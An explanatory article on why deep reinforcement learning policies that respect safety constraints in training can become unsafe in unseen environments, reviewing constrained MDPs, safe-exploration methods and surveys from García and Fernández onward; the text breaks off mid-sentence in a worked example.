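# Why deep reinforcement learning policies can become unsafe in unseen environments, and what surveys of safe exploration contribute

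## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and unseen environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a deep neural network. Researchers use the method to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms, vehicles and insulin dosing. Most of this training takes place in simulators, but the controller then has to work in a different environment, such as in a real building, on another patient or on a floor with less grip. A controller that stayed within its safety limits throughout training can exceed them in the new environment.

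### The agent and its policy

The standard mathematical model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, and the agent, the program that acts, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

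For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the state includes the robot's position and speed and the locations of people and furniture. An action is a pair of wheel speeds. The transition probabilities depend on the physics of rubber wheels on that floor and on the habits of the people in the corridor. A designer might set a reward of 10 for each delivered parcel and subtract 0.01 for every step, so that faster trips score higher.

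The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the learned rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its face value. Since chance affects every run, the agent maximises an average, the expected return, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, denote by $J(\pi)$. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over runs of the policy, it is

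$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right].$$

A physical robot rarely has access to the full state. Its policy acts on sensor readings, which the literature calls an observation, so the robot takes the same action in two different situations if they produce the same readings.

When there are only a few states, an algorithm can store the best action for each in a table. This doesn't work for a robot with a laser scanner and a camera, which almost never receives exactly the same readings twice. A neural network replaces the table with a function, and training adjusts the function's many parameters until the actions earn a high return. The function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the robot can cope with new readings that resemble those from training. But it also gives an output for inputs far from anything in training, and training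 has done nothing to make those outputs sensible.

### Safety as a constraint

A high expected return does not make a policy safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone that achieves high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each dangerous event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* raises two objections to this. First, the right penalty cannot be calculated from a safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent within its safety limits during training, even if the final policy is safe.

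Their alternative, and the usual one in the field, is to keep safety apart from reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $d$ for it:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \text{where} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right].$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost, which has the same form as the expected return.

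Suppose the delivery robot receives a cost of 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning, includes a binary cost like this for collisions with solid obstacles. The goal in the formula is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected discounted number of collisions per trip is at most $d$.

With $d = 0.1$ and no discounting, the budget allows an average of one collision in ten trips. Because the constraint applies to the mean, a robot that has ten collisions in one trip and none in the other ninety-nine also meets it. Discounting loosens the constraint further. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total, so a robot that hit something at step 300 of every trip would still be within budget. Undiscounted totals, which Ray and colleagues also allow, avoid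 the problem with late collisions.

Stricter constraints can allow only a small probability that the total cost exceeds some level, or forbid violations at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the step-by-step requirement is hard to satisfy through learning, and that engineers often enforce it with a separate mechanism, such as a shield, which checks the policy's proposed actions while it runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists weaknesses of the constrained approach, including that the threshold is difficult to choose and that a constraint on long-run expectations does not prevent a fatal event in the short term.

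Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by way of a penalty that adjusts itself. They subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward, where the number $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) acts as a price on cost. After each round of training the algorithm measures the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ and changes the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size and $\lambda$ never below zero. If the robot collides too often the price goes up, and if it has budget to spare the price comes down. The measured costs all come from the training environments. The expectation in the constraint depends on the transition probabilities as much as on the policy, and a policy that meets the budget under one set of probabilities may exceed it under another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*,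 accordingly call the guarantees of such algorithms "distribution-dependent".

### Harm during learning and harm in deployment

An agent can cause harm both during training and after deployment. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning can apply to either period or both. The causes of harm differ between the two periods, and so do the ways of measuring it.

Exploration is the main cause of unsafe behaviour during learning. An agent that always took the action it currently rated best would never find out whether another was better, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-rated one otherwise. With ε at 0.1 and ten decisions a second, the delivery robot would make about one random move every second, whether in an empty hall or at the top of a staircase. García and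 Fernández call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions" and observe that ε-greedy exploration may constantly crash a robot helicopter. They add that an agent exploring at random has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Only outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations, avoids this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point with the example of learning about tigers by buying either a tiger or a book. According to the same paper, more refined exploration is not automatically safer, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

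Safe exploration aims to avoid unacceptable harm while an agent tries new actions during learning. It matters most when the learning takes place in the physical world. In a simulator, a robot can crash ten thousand times and waste only computing time, so the concern is how the finished policy behaves afterwards. Ray and colleagues' evaluation protocol measures the average cost over the whole of training and separately checks whether the final policy meets its constraints. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other.

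Deployment also takes two forms. In the first, engineers freeze the policy, so its parameters stay as they were at the end of training. Using a frozen policy in a new environment is called zero-shot deployment. The policy can still adjust to what has happened so far in the current run if its network has memory. In the second form, the parameters keep changing with experience in the new environment. The agent can then correct its mistakes, but it first has to make them or come close, so it faces the risks of exploration again, this time where collisions are real.

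Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend the study of policies that are not updated after training on practical grounds. Current algorithms are often too slow and too unsafe to learn from scratch in the real world. Verification and auditing are expensive, and engineers would probably have to repeat them after every update. Even an agent that will keep learning must already perform reasonably well to be deployed safely. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) notes that earlier work on moving policies between environments typically tried to reduce the number of trials needed in the new one, and did not investigate what might go wrong when the policy first ran there, before any adaptation.

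### What "unseen" can mean

An unseen environment is one that the agent did not meet in training. The word covers cases of very unequal difficulty. Kirk and colleagues describe them by means of a context, a seed or list of parameters that fixes everything particular to one environment and stays constant through a run. For the delivery robot the context would hold the floor plan, the friction of the floor, the weight of the parcel and the material of the doors. The agent trains on one set of contexts and the researcher tests it on another. (Their model, the contextual Markov decision process, shares the abbreviation CMDP with the constrained one but has no costs or budgets in it.)

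The mildest case is a new environment from the same family as the training environments. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol trains the agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range from which those levels came. Safety Gym, the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, draws a new layout of objects at the start of every run, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. If a policy has trained on enough environments from a family, there is a statistical reason to expect it to behave similarly in the next one.

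An unseen environment may contain the same kinds of things as the training environment but differ in a physical parameter, such as the friction of the floor. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for the conditions under which robot arms fail, varies the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.2, the mass of the object from 0.05 to 2 kilograms, the number of obstacles and several other quantities. Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where the test value lies inside the training range, from extrapolation, where it lies outside. A robot that trained on friction between 0.4 and 1.0 interpolates at 0.7 and extrapolates at 0.1. In an intermediate case, each value is familiar but the combination is new, as when a robot that trained with light parcels on wet floors and heavy parcels on dry ones has to carry a heavy parcel across a wet floor. Domain randomization draws such parameters at random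 during training, which widens the range of familiar values.

The hardest case is something of a kind that training did not contain at all, such as a glass door. If the simulator had only opaque walls, it had no transparency setting to vary. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that laser light may also pass through a pane, leaving the obstacle off the robot's map. The paper's system, built solely to find architectural glass, adds a camera, and its best version covered 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes. It supplies maps to a navigation planner and does not use reinforcement learning, but a learned policy that relied on the same laser would receive readings that wrongly showed an open corridor.

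Whether a new situation falls within a policy's training depends on the training as much as on the world. If some of the simulated buildings have glass doors and the laser is modelled realistically, the next glass door is a new instance of something the policy has trained on. This is harder to judge for patients than for buildings. Kwon and colleagues stress that the controller cannot observe the traits that make one person's glucose respond differently from another's, so it has no direct reading to show that a patient falls outside its training.

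Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between training and deployment environments. The slippery floor and the glass door are clear examples. The new floor plan is an example only in the weak sense that a finite set of training plans never matches the whole population of floor plans.

### Acceptable and unacceptable failure

Research on generalisation has mostly asked how much reward a policy loses in a new environment. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the expected return in the training environments minus that in the test environments. Kwon and colleagues use the term safety generalization gap for the corresponding loss of safety. With a cost signal one can write it as

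$$J_c(\pi;\ \text{unseen}) - J_c(\pi;\ \text{training}).$$

Kirk and colleagues caution that a policy that acts at random has a generalization gap of about zero because it performs equally badly everywhere. The same caution applies to the safety gap, since a robot that collides constantly in every building has none. The cost in the unseen environment therefore has to be reported alongside the gap.

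The gap in return and the gap in safety can occur separately. A delivery robot that stops at an unfamiliar obstacle delivers late and earns a lower return, but hurts nobody. If it drives into a person instead, no number of punctual deliveries makes up for the harm. On a slippery floor, a robot might even deliver on time, with almost the same return, while hitting more people at corners. *ROBOGATE* includes this distinction in its scoring, treating a collision as a hard safety violation with zero tolerance and a timeout as degraded performance. The same cause can lead to either kind of failure. *TOPGN* (2024), a method for detecting transparent obstacles by laser, reports that with very thin or sharply angled glass the robot "could get stuck or collide".

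*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another kind of failure, in which agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent may still avoid obstacles but navigate to the wrong place. The paper suggests that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can reach worse states than an incapable one.

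Stopping can be an acceptable failure for a wheeled robot, but not for every machine. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a better criterion from the car industry, the minimum risk condition. After a fault, the system must reach a configuration whose remaining risk is bounded and acceptable, as a self-driving car does when it pulls over. Cutting the power may not achieve this. An insulin controller has no equivalent of pulling over. Kwon and colleagues count blood glucose below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL as failures, so withholding insulin when the controller is uncertain moves the patient away from the lower limit but towards the upper one.

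## What surveys of safe exploration cover

García and Fernández submitted their survey in December 2013 and published it in August 2015. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning high-return policies in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The definition is broad because this requirement may apply during learning, deployment or both. It includes methods that crash a simulated helicopter thousands of times before producing a careful policy, as well as methods that avoid crashes from the first flight.

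The survey divides the methods into two branches. Those in the first change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent maximises. Those in the second keep the usual criterion, expected return, and change how the agent explores. García and Fernández acknowledge that a new criterion also alters exploration, so the boundary is partly a matter of convention. Most work on new criteria aims to produce a safe policy by the end of training, whereas most work on exploration aims to prevent accidents during training.

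### Changing the optimisation criterion

Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average return, however widely the individual runs vary. The worst-case criterion ranks them by the lowest return that can occur. It selects the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}[R],$$

where $R$ is the return and $w$ ranges over the sequences of states and actions that the policy can produce.

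García and Fernández illustrate the difference with an example from a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger, which has three states and two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$. Policy $\pi$ has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst-case return of only $44 + 2\gamma$. Policy $\mu$ has a return of $310 + 2\gamma$ both on average and in the worst case. An agent that maximises expected return chooses $\pi$, which is better by one point on average, while an agent that follows the worst-case criterion chooses $\mu$, because the return from $\pi$ can be 266 points lower.

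Heger also turned the criterion into a learning algorithm. It is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates, for each state and action, the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Heger's version updates its estimate by

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right).$$

In Heger's algorithm, the estimate of an action's value can go down but never up. If a delivery robot once slid down the stairs after turning left at a landing, its estimate for that turn stays low even if the next thousand left turns go well. Chris Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff and random disturbances, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. He proposed a compromise that values the next state by a weighted mix of the values of its best and worst actions. With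 equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it did sometimes reach the goal.

A second form of the worst-case criterion comes closest to the problem of unseen environments. Here the uncertainty lies in the transition probabilities themselves. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible models of the environment, and the agent looks for the policy with the best expected return under the least favourable model:

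$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R].$$

For the delivery robot, $\mathcal{P}$ might contain one model for each floor friction between 0.4 and 1.0. Under the criterion, a policy's score would be its average performance on the floor where it performs worst. García and Fernández explain that engineers estimate their models from noisy or scarce data, that the real system may change while the policy runs, and that the resulting errors can be fatal in physical systems.

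The protection covers only the models in the set, so it does not cover a floor with a friction of 0.1. A second limitation is that the criterion protects the return, which a policy can maintain while causing more collisions. The survey covers this form briefly. Its taxonomy lists two works on it, and its later table comparing individual methods includes neither.

Worst-case methods can give up a great deal of return to guard against events that may never happen. Risk-sensitive methods strike a balance by subtracting a measure of risk from the expected return:

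$$\max_\pi\ \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\omega\right).$$

Here $\omega$ is the risk and $\beta$ is its weight. A common choice for $\omega$ is the variance of the return. Suppose one delivery policy earns 10 on every trip and another earns either 8 or 16, with equal probability. The second has a mean of 12 and a variance of 16. With $\beta = 0.25$ it scores $12 - 4 = 8$, below the first policy's 10, although its worst trip earns only 2 points less and its best trip earns 6 points more. García and Fernández object that variance penalises unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones, and that it can understate rare but very severe losses.

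An older method maximises $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, which for small $\beta$ is approximately $\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$. A negative $\beta$ penalises variance here, although the survey's general definition of risk sensitivity uses the opposite sign. García and Fernández report two proofs from 2012 that this criterion is equivalent to a worst-case criterion over a set of models. Penalising variance can therefore also give some protection against errors in the model.

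However, low variance does not imply low risk. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an error state, which is an undesirable or dangerous state. García and Fernández reproduce a grid world from that paper to show how this risk differs from variance. The agent tries to move north, south, east or west, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three directions instead. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching either of two goals, one beside an error state and the other in a safer part of the grid. Every other move earns 0, including a move into an error state, which ends the run.

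Without discounting, the return of a run is 1 when the agent reaches a goal and 0 when it does not. A policy that reaches a goal with probability $p$ has an expected return of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.24 for a policy that succeeds in 60% of runs, and about 0.02 for one that heads straight for the error states and reaches a goal by accident in 2% of runs. The second policy is far more dangerous, but its return varies less. With $\beta = 3$, subtracting $\beta$ times the variance from the expected return gives the second policy the better score, at −0.04 against −0.12. A small $\beta$ would avoid this mistake, because the expected return would dominate the score. The worst-case criterion rates the two policies equally, since every policy in this grid has the same worst outcome.

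Geibel and Wysotzki's own measure does separate them, giving risks of 40% and 98% if every run that misses the goals ends in an error state. They compute the risk by assigning a cost of 1 to entering an error state, then look for a good policy whose expected cost stays below a threshold. This makes the task a constrained Markov decision process. But the agent has to estimate the risk from experience. García and Fernández point out that the agent must enter error states repeatedly, for example by crashing a helicopter, before it can learn to avoid them.

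The survey's last main group of criteria consists of constraints, which are more varied than the cost budget that later became standard. Some require the expected return to stay above a minimum, which suits an engineer who has a decent policy and wants to improve it without ever doing much worse. Others limit the variance of the return. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel allow only policies that can get back to the initial state with a chosen probability; a helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot get back. Naoki Abe and colleagues imposed legal and business limits on debt collection in an application that the New York State tax department put into use.

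Many of these constraints concern the return or its variance, and García and Fernández consider such constraints unsuitable for most dangerous tasks. They also warn that many constrained problems take too much computation to solve.

### Changing how the agent explores

A new criterion does little to help an agent that has not yet learned which situations are dangerous, so most methods in the second branch give the agent outside knowledge.

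One way to make exploration safer is to start from a competent policy. José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope did this to win the helicopter-hovering event at the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a population of neural networks and keeps the better ones. Their first population included networks that imitated error-free controllers, and they allowed only slight alterations. García and Fernández note that a good start does not make later exploration safe, because the agent can still reach new states where it has no information about how to act, and the probability of damage then rises greatly.

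Initial knowledge can also come from another task, through transfer learning. García and Fernández warn that in dangerous settings, learning the earlier task may itself be unsafe, and the knowledge may not suit the new task if the two differ in nature. This is one of the few places where the survey discusses moving learned behaviour from one setting to another, and the discussion is about how to begin learning again. The survey does not consider a frozen policy that runs in a new environment.

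Demonstrations can provide both a starting point for learning and data for modeling a system's dynamics. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher's helicopter flights, learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics from the recordings, computed a near-optimal policy in the model, and tested it on the real helicopter. The agent learns offline, so it does not have to try random actions in the air. However, the quality of the demonstrations limits the result, and the method does not specify what the agent should do in a state that no demonstration covers.

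A teacher can also remain available while the agent learns. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert. In some systems the teacher decides when to step in. Pablo Quintía Vidal and colleagues, for example, gave a person a wireless joystick with a button for punishing the robot. After each press, the person took control and moved the robot to a suitable position before learning resumed. García and Fernández criticise this reliance on a person's judgement because the same teacher may intervene in one situation but not in an almost identical one. Constant supervision may also take too much time.

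In other systems the agent decides when to ask for help, so it needs a way to recognise when it needs help. Jeffery Clouse's agent asked when its estimated returns for the best and worst actions were nearly equal, as a sign that it was unsure which to choose. This rule works badly in a maze, where the true values are always close together because the agent can easily get from any square to the others.

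Alexander Hans and colleagues based their rule on danger rather than uncertainty. They called a step fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and an action unsafe if it led to a fatal step. Their teacher's policy maximised the smallest future reward instead of the usual sum of rewards.

The remaining methods use no teacher and steer exploration by a measure of risk. Clement Gehring and Doina Precup measured how predictable the result of each action was. Their quantity $C(s,a)$ changes after every step by

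$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\left(|\delta| + C(s,a)\right),$$

where $\alpha'$ is a step size and $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the return that the agent expected and its revised estimate one step later. With repeated updates, $C(s,a)$ settles near minus the average size of that gap. The agent then chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + wC(s,a)$, where the weight $w$ sets how strongly it prefers predictable actions.

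The method worked on simulated helicopter hovering. But the agent can only learn that an action has erratic results by taking it several times, so this approach doesn't protect the agent early in learning, which García and Fernández list as its main weakness.

### Treating unknown states as dangerous

Among these measures of risk, García and Fernández single out how well the agent knows its current state as one that could apply to any task. This idea conflicts with R-max, a well-known exploration method that assigns the highest possible value to unknown states so that the agent will seek them out. García and Fernández consider such optimism unsafe because an unknown state may be dangerous.

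They had already built an algorithm on this idea. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management, where the equivalent of a crash is bankruptcy. The algorithm keeps a memory of cases. Each case consists of a state $s_i$ that the agent has met, the action $a_i$ to take there, and an estimate of the return from that state. When the agent meets a new state $s$, it measures the distance to every stored state,

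$$d(s, s_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - s_{i,j})^2},$$

where $j$ runs over the variables that make up the state. If the nearest stored state lies within a threshold $\theta$, the new state counts as known and its risk is 0. Otherwise it counts as unknown and its risk is 1.

Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of its distance from a wall in metres and its speed in metres per second, and that $\theta$ is 0.2. The memory holds one case, at 1.0 metre and 0.5 metres per second. A new state at 1.1 metres and 0.6 metres per second is about 0.14 away, so the robot uses the stored action. A state at 0.6 metres and 0.9 metres per second, where the robot is closer to the wall and moving faster than in the stored case, is about 0.57 away. This is more than $\theta$, so a teacher takes over.

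The teacher in García and Fernández's experiments was an automatic controller that they assumed to be safe but far from optimal. A controller that drives the delivery robot slowly down the middle of every corridor would be an example.

In the first of two learning stages, the agent builds a memory that reproduces the teacher's behaviour. Simply recording everything the teacher does failed in an informal test. After 100 helicopter flights and 600,000 stored cases, the agent still crashed the helicopter continually. García and Fernández attribute this to accumulated errors. Each stored action differs slightly from what the teacher would have done in the exact current state, and these differences gradually carry the helicopter into states far from any stored case, where the nearest case's action is badly wrong.

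The copy therefore does the flying. In known states, the agent uses its memory. When the state is unknown, the teacher acts and the agent stores the teacher's action as a new case, so the memory grows to cover the states that the copy actually reaches. When the memory becomes too large to search in time, the algorithm deletes the cases it has used least.

In the second stage the agent tries to improve on the teacher. It first estimates the return from each stored state by running the policy and averaging the results. After that, each run proceeds as follows.

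1. The agent finds the stored case nearest to the current state.
2. If the case lies within $\theta$, the agent takes the stored action plus a small random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. If the case lies further away, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known state.
4. At the end of the run, the algorithm updates the memory only if the total reward was close to that of the best run so far. Runs that end in accidents therefore leave no trace in the policy.

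The designer sets the risk through $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is zero, the agent repeats what it knows and learns nothing. A large $\sigma$ makes its experiments bigger and takes it more often into distant unknown states, where an accident is more likely.

The scheme's safety depends on its assumptions. García and Fernández assume that all error states lie outside the known region and that nearby states call for similar actions. The scheme also needs a teacher that can bring the agent back from an unknown state. They claim only that the teacher's actions should be safer than random ones, not that it can always bring the agent back.

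In the 2015 survey, García and Fernández acknowledge that the teacher in their own algorithm may take over too late to prevent damage, because the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A later version makes the probability of following the teacher rise smoothly with the distance from known states. They developed this version further in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

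When a policy moves to a new environment, the distance test is also limited because it can detect only differences in the state variables. If the floor is more slippery than before but the state does not include friction, the robot's speed and distance from the wall can exactly match those in a stored case. The distance from the stored case is then zero and the algorithm reports no risk, but the stored action may still end in a collision. A glass door causes a similar problem when the laser readings look like those of an open corridor. The test works better for changes that appear in the state, such as an unusual speed.

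### What the 2015 survey can be cited for

Some of the survey's conclusions have held up. García and Fernández found that researchers defined risk in so many ways that their methods produced different "safe" policies, which made a common benchmark hard to design. Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym later provided one for methods that keep costs within a budget. García and Fernández also recommended combining an immediate check on the current state with a learned estimate of long-term risk, because the check may come too late and the estimate does not work at the start of learning. They thought learned models of the environment were especially promising, because an agent with a model can predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

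The survey comes closest to discussing unseen environments in its conclusion, where García and Fernández remark that parameters learned in simulation often do not carry over to reality, and that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications. For instance, if simulated wheels never slip, a policy can save time by braking late before every corner, but the same habit causes collisions on a real floor.

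García and Fernández cite no source for the remark and report no experiment on it. They use it to argue for algorithms that can learn directly on robots, with safe reinforcement learning to limit the damage. In zero-shot deployment, by contrast, all the learning takes place before deployment.

The survey contains no experiment that trained a policy by deep reinforcement learning and then measured its safety in an unseen environment, largely because deep reinforcement learning was only beginning when the manuscript was submitted. The survey does, however, cover tasks too large for an algorithm to handle with a lookup table. Of the 30 rows in its main table of methods, 12 concern tasks with a small, discrete set of states and actions, for which a lookup table is enough. Nine concern large or continuous state spaces with a few discrete actions, and the other nine concern tasks where both the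 state and action spaces are large or continuous.

Neural networks appear in the survey, including those that evolved from imitated helicopter controllers, but none of the work it covers is deep reinforcement learning in the present sense. The survey also covers some work on real systems, such as the tax application, Abbeel's helicopters and a small humanoid robot that learned from human rewards and guidance. These studies do not compare a policy's accident rate in its training environment with its rate in a new one.

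Apart from a short discussion of uncertain models, the survey's formulas describe one environment with one set of transition probabilities. "Deployment" in the survey's definition therefore means running the finished policy after learning has ended, in an environment that has not necessarily changed. A policy may be unsafe even in the same environment, for example because the agent maximised average return and ignored rare disasters.

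A paper can cite García and Fernández for the definition, the classification of methods, the dangers of random exploration, and the observation that researchers already worried about simulators. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the survey, together with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the general need to avoid catastrophic failures in applications such as driving and healthcare. The claim that deep reinforcement learning policies become unsafe in unseen environments needs other evidence. To support it, researchers have to train such a policy and count unsafe events in both the training environment and an unseen one.

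A survey is good evidence of how researchers define a problem and which methods they have tried. The failure rates it reports come from individual experiments, and readers need the original papers to find out how many runs there were, whether the test environment really differed from the training environment, and whether the researchers measured accidents or only a drop in reward.

### Later surveys

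Later surveys had much more deep reinforcement learning to cover. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024), reviews algorithms, theory, applications and benchmarks. It describes an earlier survey by Lukas Brunke and colleagues, which approaches the subject from control theory and robotics. An April 2026 survey by Kushwaha and colleagues concentrates on constrained Markov decision processes and extends them to several agents that learn together. It also mentions a 2024 review by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, which compares and connects ways of formulating safety constraints. Kirk and colleagues' survey belongs to the separate literature on generalisation.

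| Survey | Scope | Notion of safety | Treatment of a changed environment | Evidence it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | Methods that change the criterion or the exploration | Many, including worst case, variance, error states and unknown states | Worst case over a set of models; a closing remark on simulators | Methods up to about 2014, without deep reinforcement learning |
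| Brunke and colleagues, 2022 | Control theory and robotics | Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints | Robust and adaptive control | Research on learning and control |
| Gu and colleagues, 2022 and 2024 | Methods, theory, applications and benchmarks | Five definitions; mainly limits on expected cost | Not among the survey's five guiding questions | Algorithms, theoretical results and benchmarks, with most applications in simulation |
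| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026 | Constrained Markov decision processes, for one agent or several | Limits on expected cost; also limits at every step | A related but separate problem, robust reinforcement learning | Theorems, algorithms and software libraries |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2021 and 2023 | Zero-shot generalisation | None built into the model | The central subject | Methods and benchmarks, with performance measured mainly by return |

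Gu and colleagues begin with five definitions of safety. Two are general definitions from a dictionary and an encyclopedia: protection from danger, and the control of known dangers to an acceptable level. The third requires the agent never to enter a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under the fourth, an agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in accordance with human desires. The fifth, from Moldovan and Abbeel, requires the agent to be able to return to any state it has visited, so that it can undo its mistakes. Only the fourth definition mentions generalisation, and it does not specify how to measure generalisation.

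The review's formal treatment is narrower than these definitions because it uses a constrained Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities. The review is organised around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much training data this takes, how far applications have progressed, which benchmarks give a fair test, and what challenges remain. None of these is specifically about a change of environment, though the topic could come up under several of them.

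Gu and colleagues observe that most applications of reinforcement learning are only simulations that do not take safety into account. They mention some real-world experiments but consider reinforcement learning far from ready for real use.

Surveys of safe exploration also explain why a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning is hard to design. The agent may be unsafe during learning if the costs are too lenient, but it may earn a very poor return if they are too strict, for instance with a budget of zero. A benchmark's results therefore depend on its designers' choice of costs and limits, even when the environment stays the same.

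Kushwaha and colleagues use a stricter definition than García and Fernández. It requires the agent to satisfy its safety constraints during training *and* deployment. Taken literally, it excludes a method that lets the agent crash in a simulator during training, even if the final policy is safe.

Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish safe reinforcement learning, which starts from explicit constraints, from robust reinforcement learning, which prepares a policy for an uncertain model or hostile disturbances. The two share techniques, such as optimising against the worst case. García and Fernández had earlier treated optimising for the worst case over a set of models as part of safe reinforcement learning. A reader who looks only at surveys of constrained methods may therefore miss work that is directly relevant to changed environments.

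The theory in Kushwaha and colleagues' survey shows how closely a guarantee can depend on one environment. For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy that respects the budget. Its unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted count of how often the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The expected cost is the sum of $c(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and it has to stay within the budget $d$. The counts also have to be possible in the environment. Apart from a constant scaling factor, this means

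$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$. On the right-hand side, the first term counts the starts in state $s$ and the second counts the discounted arrivals from other states or from $s$ itself.

The program uses fixed transition probabilities $P$ and limits the expected cost only under those probabilities. Under other probabilities, the same policy leads to different counts and so a different cost. Deep reinforcement learning methods usually cannot solve such a program because the state space is too large and the probabilities are unknown, so they estimate the cost from sampled runs.

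Brunke and colleagues' survey covers robust and adaptive control, two branches of engineering that have long dealt with imperfect models. A robust controller works across a specified range of models, and an adaptive controller adjusts itself as the system's behaviour becomes clearer. According to Gu and colleagues, the survey also distinguishes soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. These distinctions matter when the environment changes, because a policy in a new building may keep its average number of collisions within a limit and still violate a rule that forbids any collision.

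The model in Kirk and colleagues' survey lets the environment vary but lacks the cost signal used in surveys of constrained methods, whose model usually has only one environment. To study whether a policy remains safe in an unseen environment, researchers need a set of environments divided into training and test groups and a cost measured in each group. Kwon and colleagues' safety generalization gap uses both.

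## Why a policy that is safe in training can be unsafe elsewhere

A policy that met its cost budget in training can exceed it elsewhere because of how the constraint adds up costs, because of errors in the simulator, because of how neural networks learn, or because the training environments left the goal ambiguous. These causes often act together but need different remedies.

### Averages hide bad cases

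Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in ten equally likely simulated buildings, with a budget of 10 for the expected cost of a trip. In nine of the buildings the finished policy has an expected cost of 2. In the tenth, which has a long ramp, the expected cost is 60. The average is

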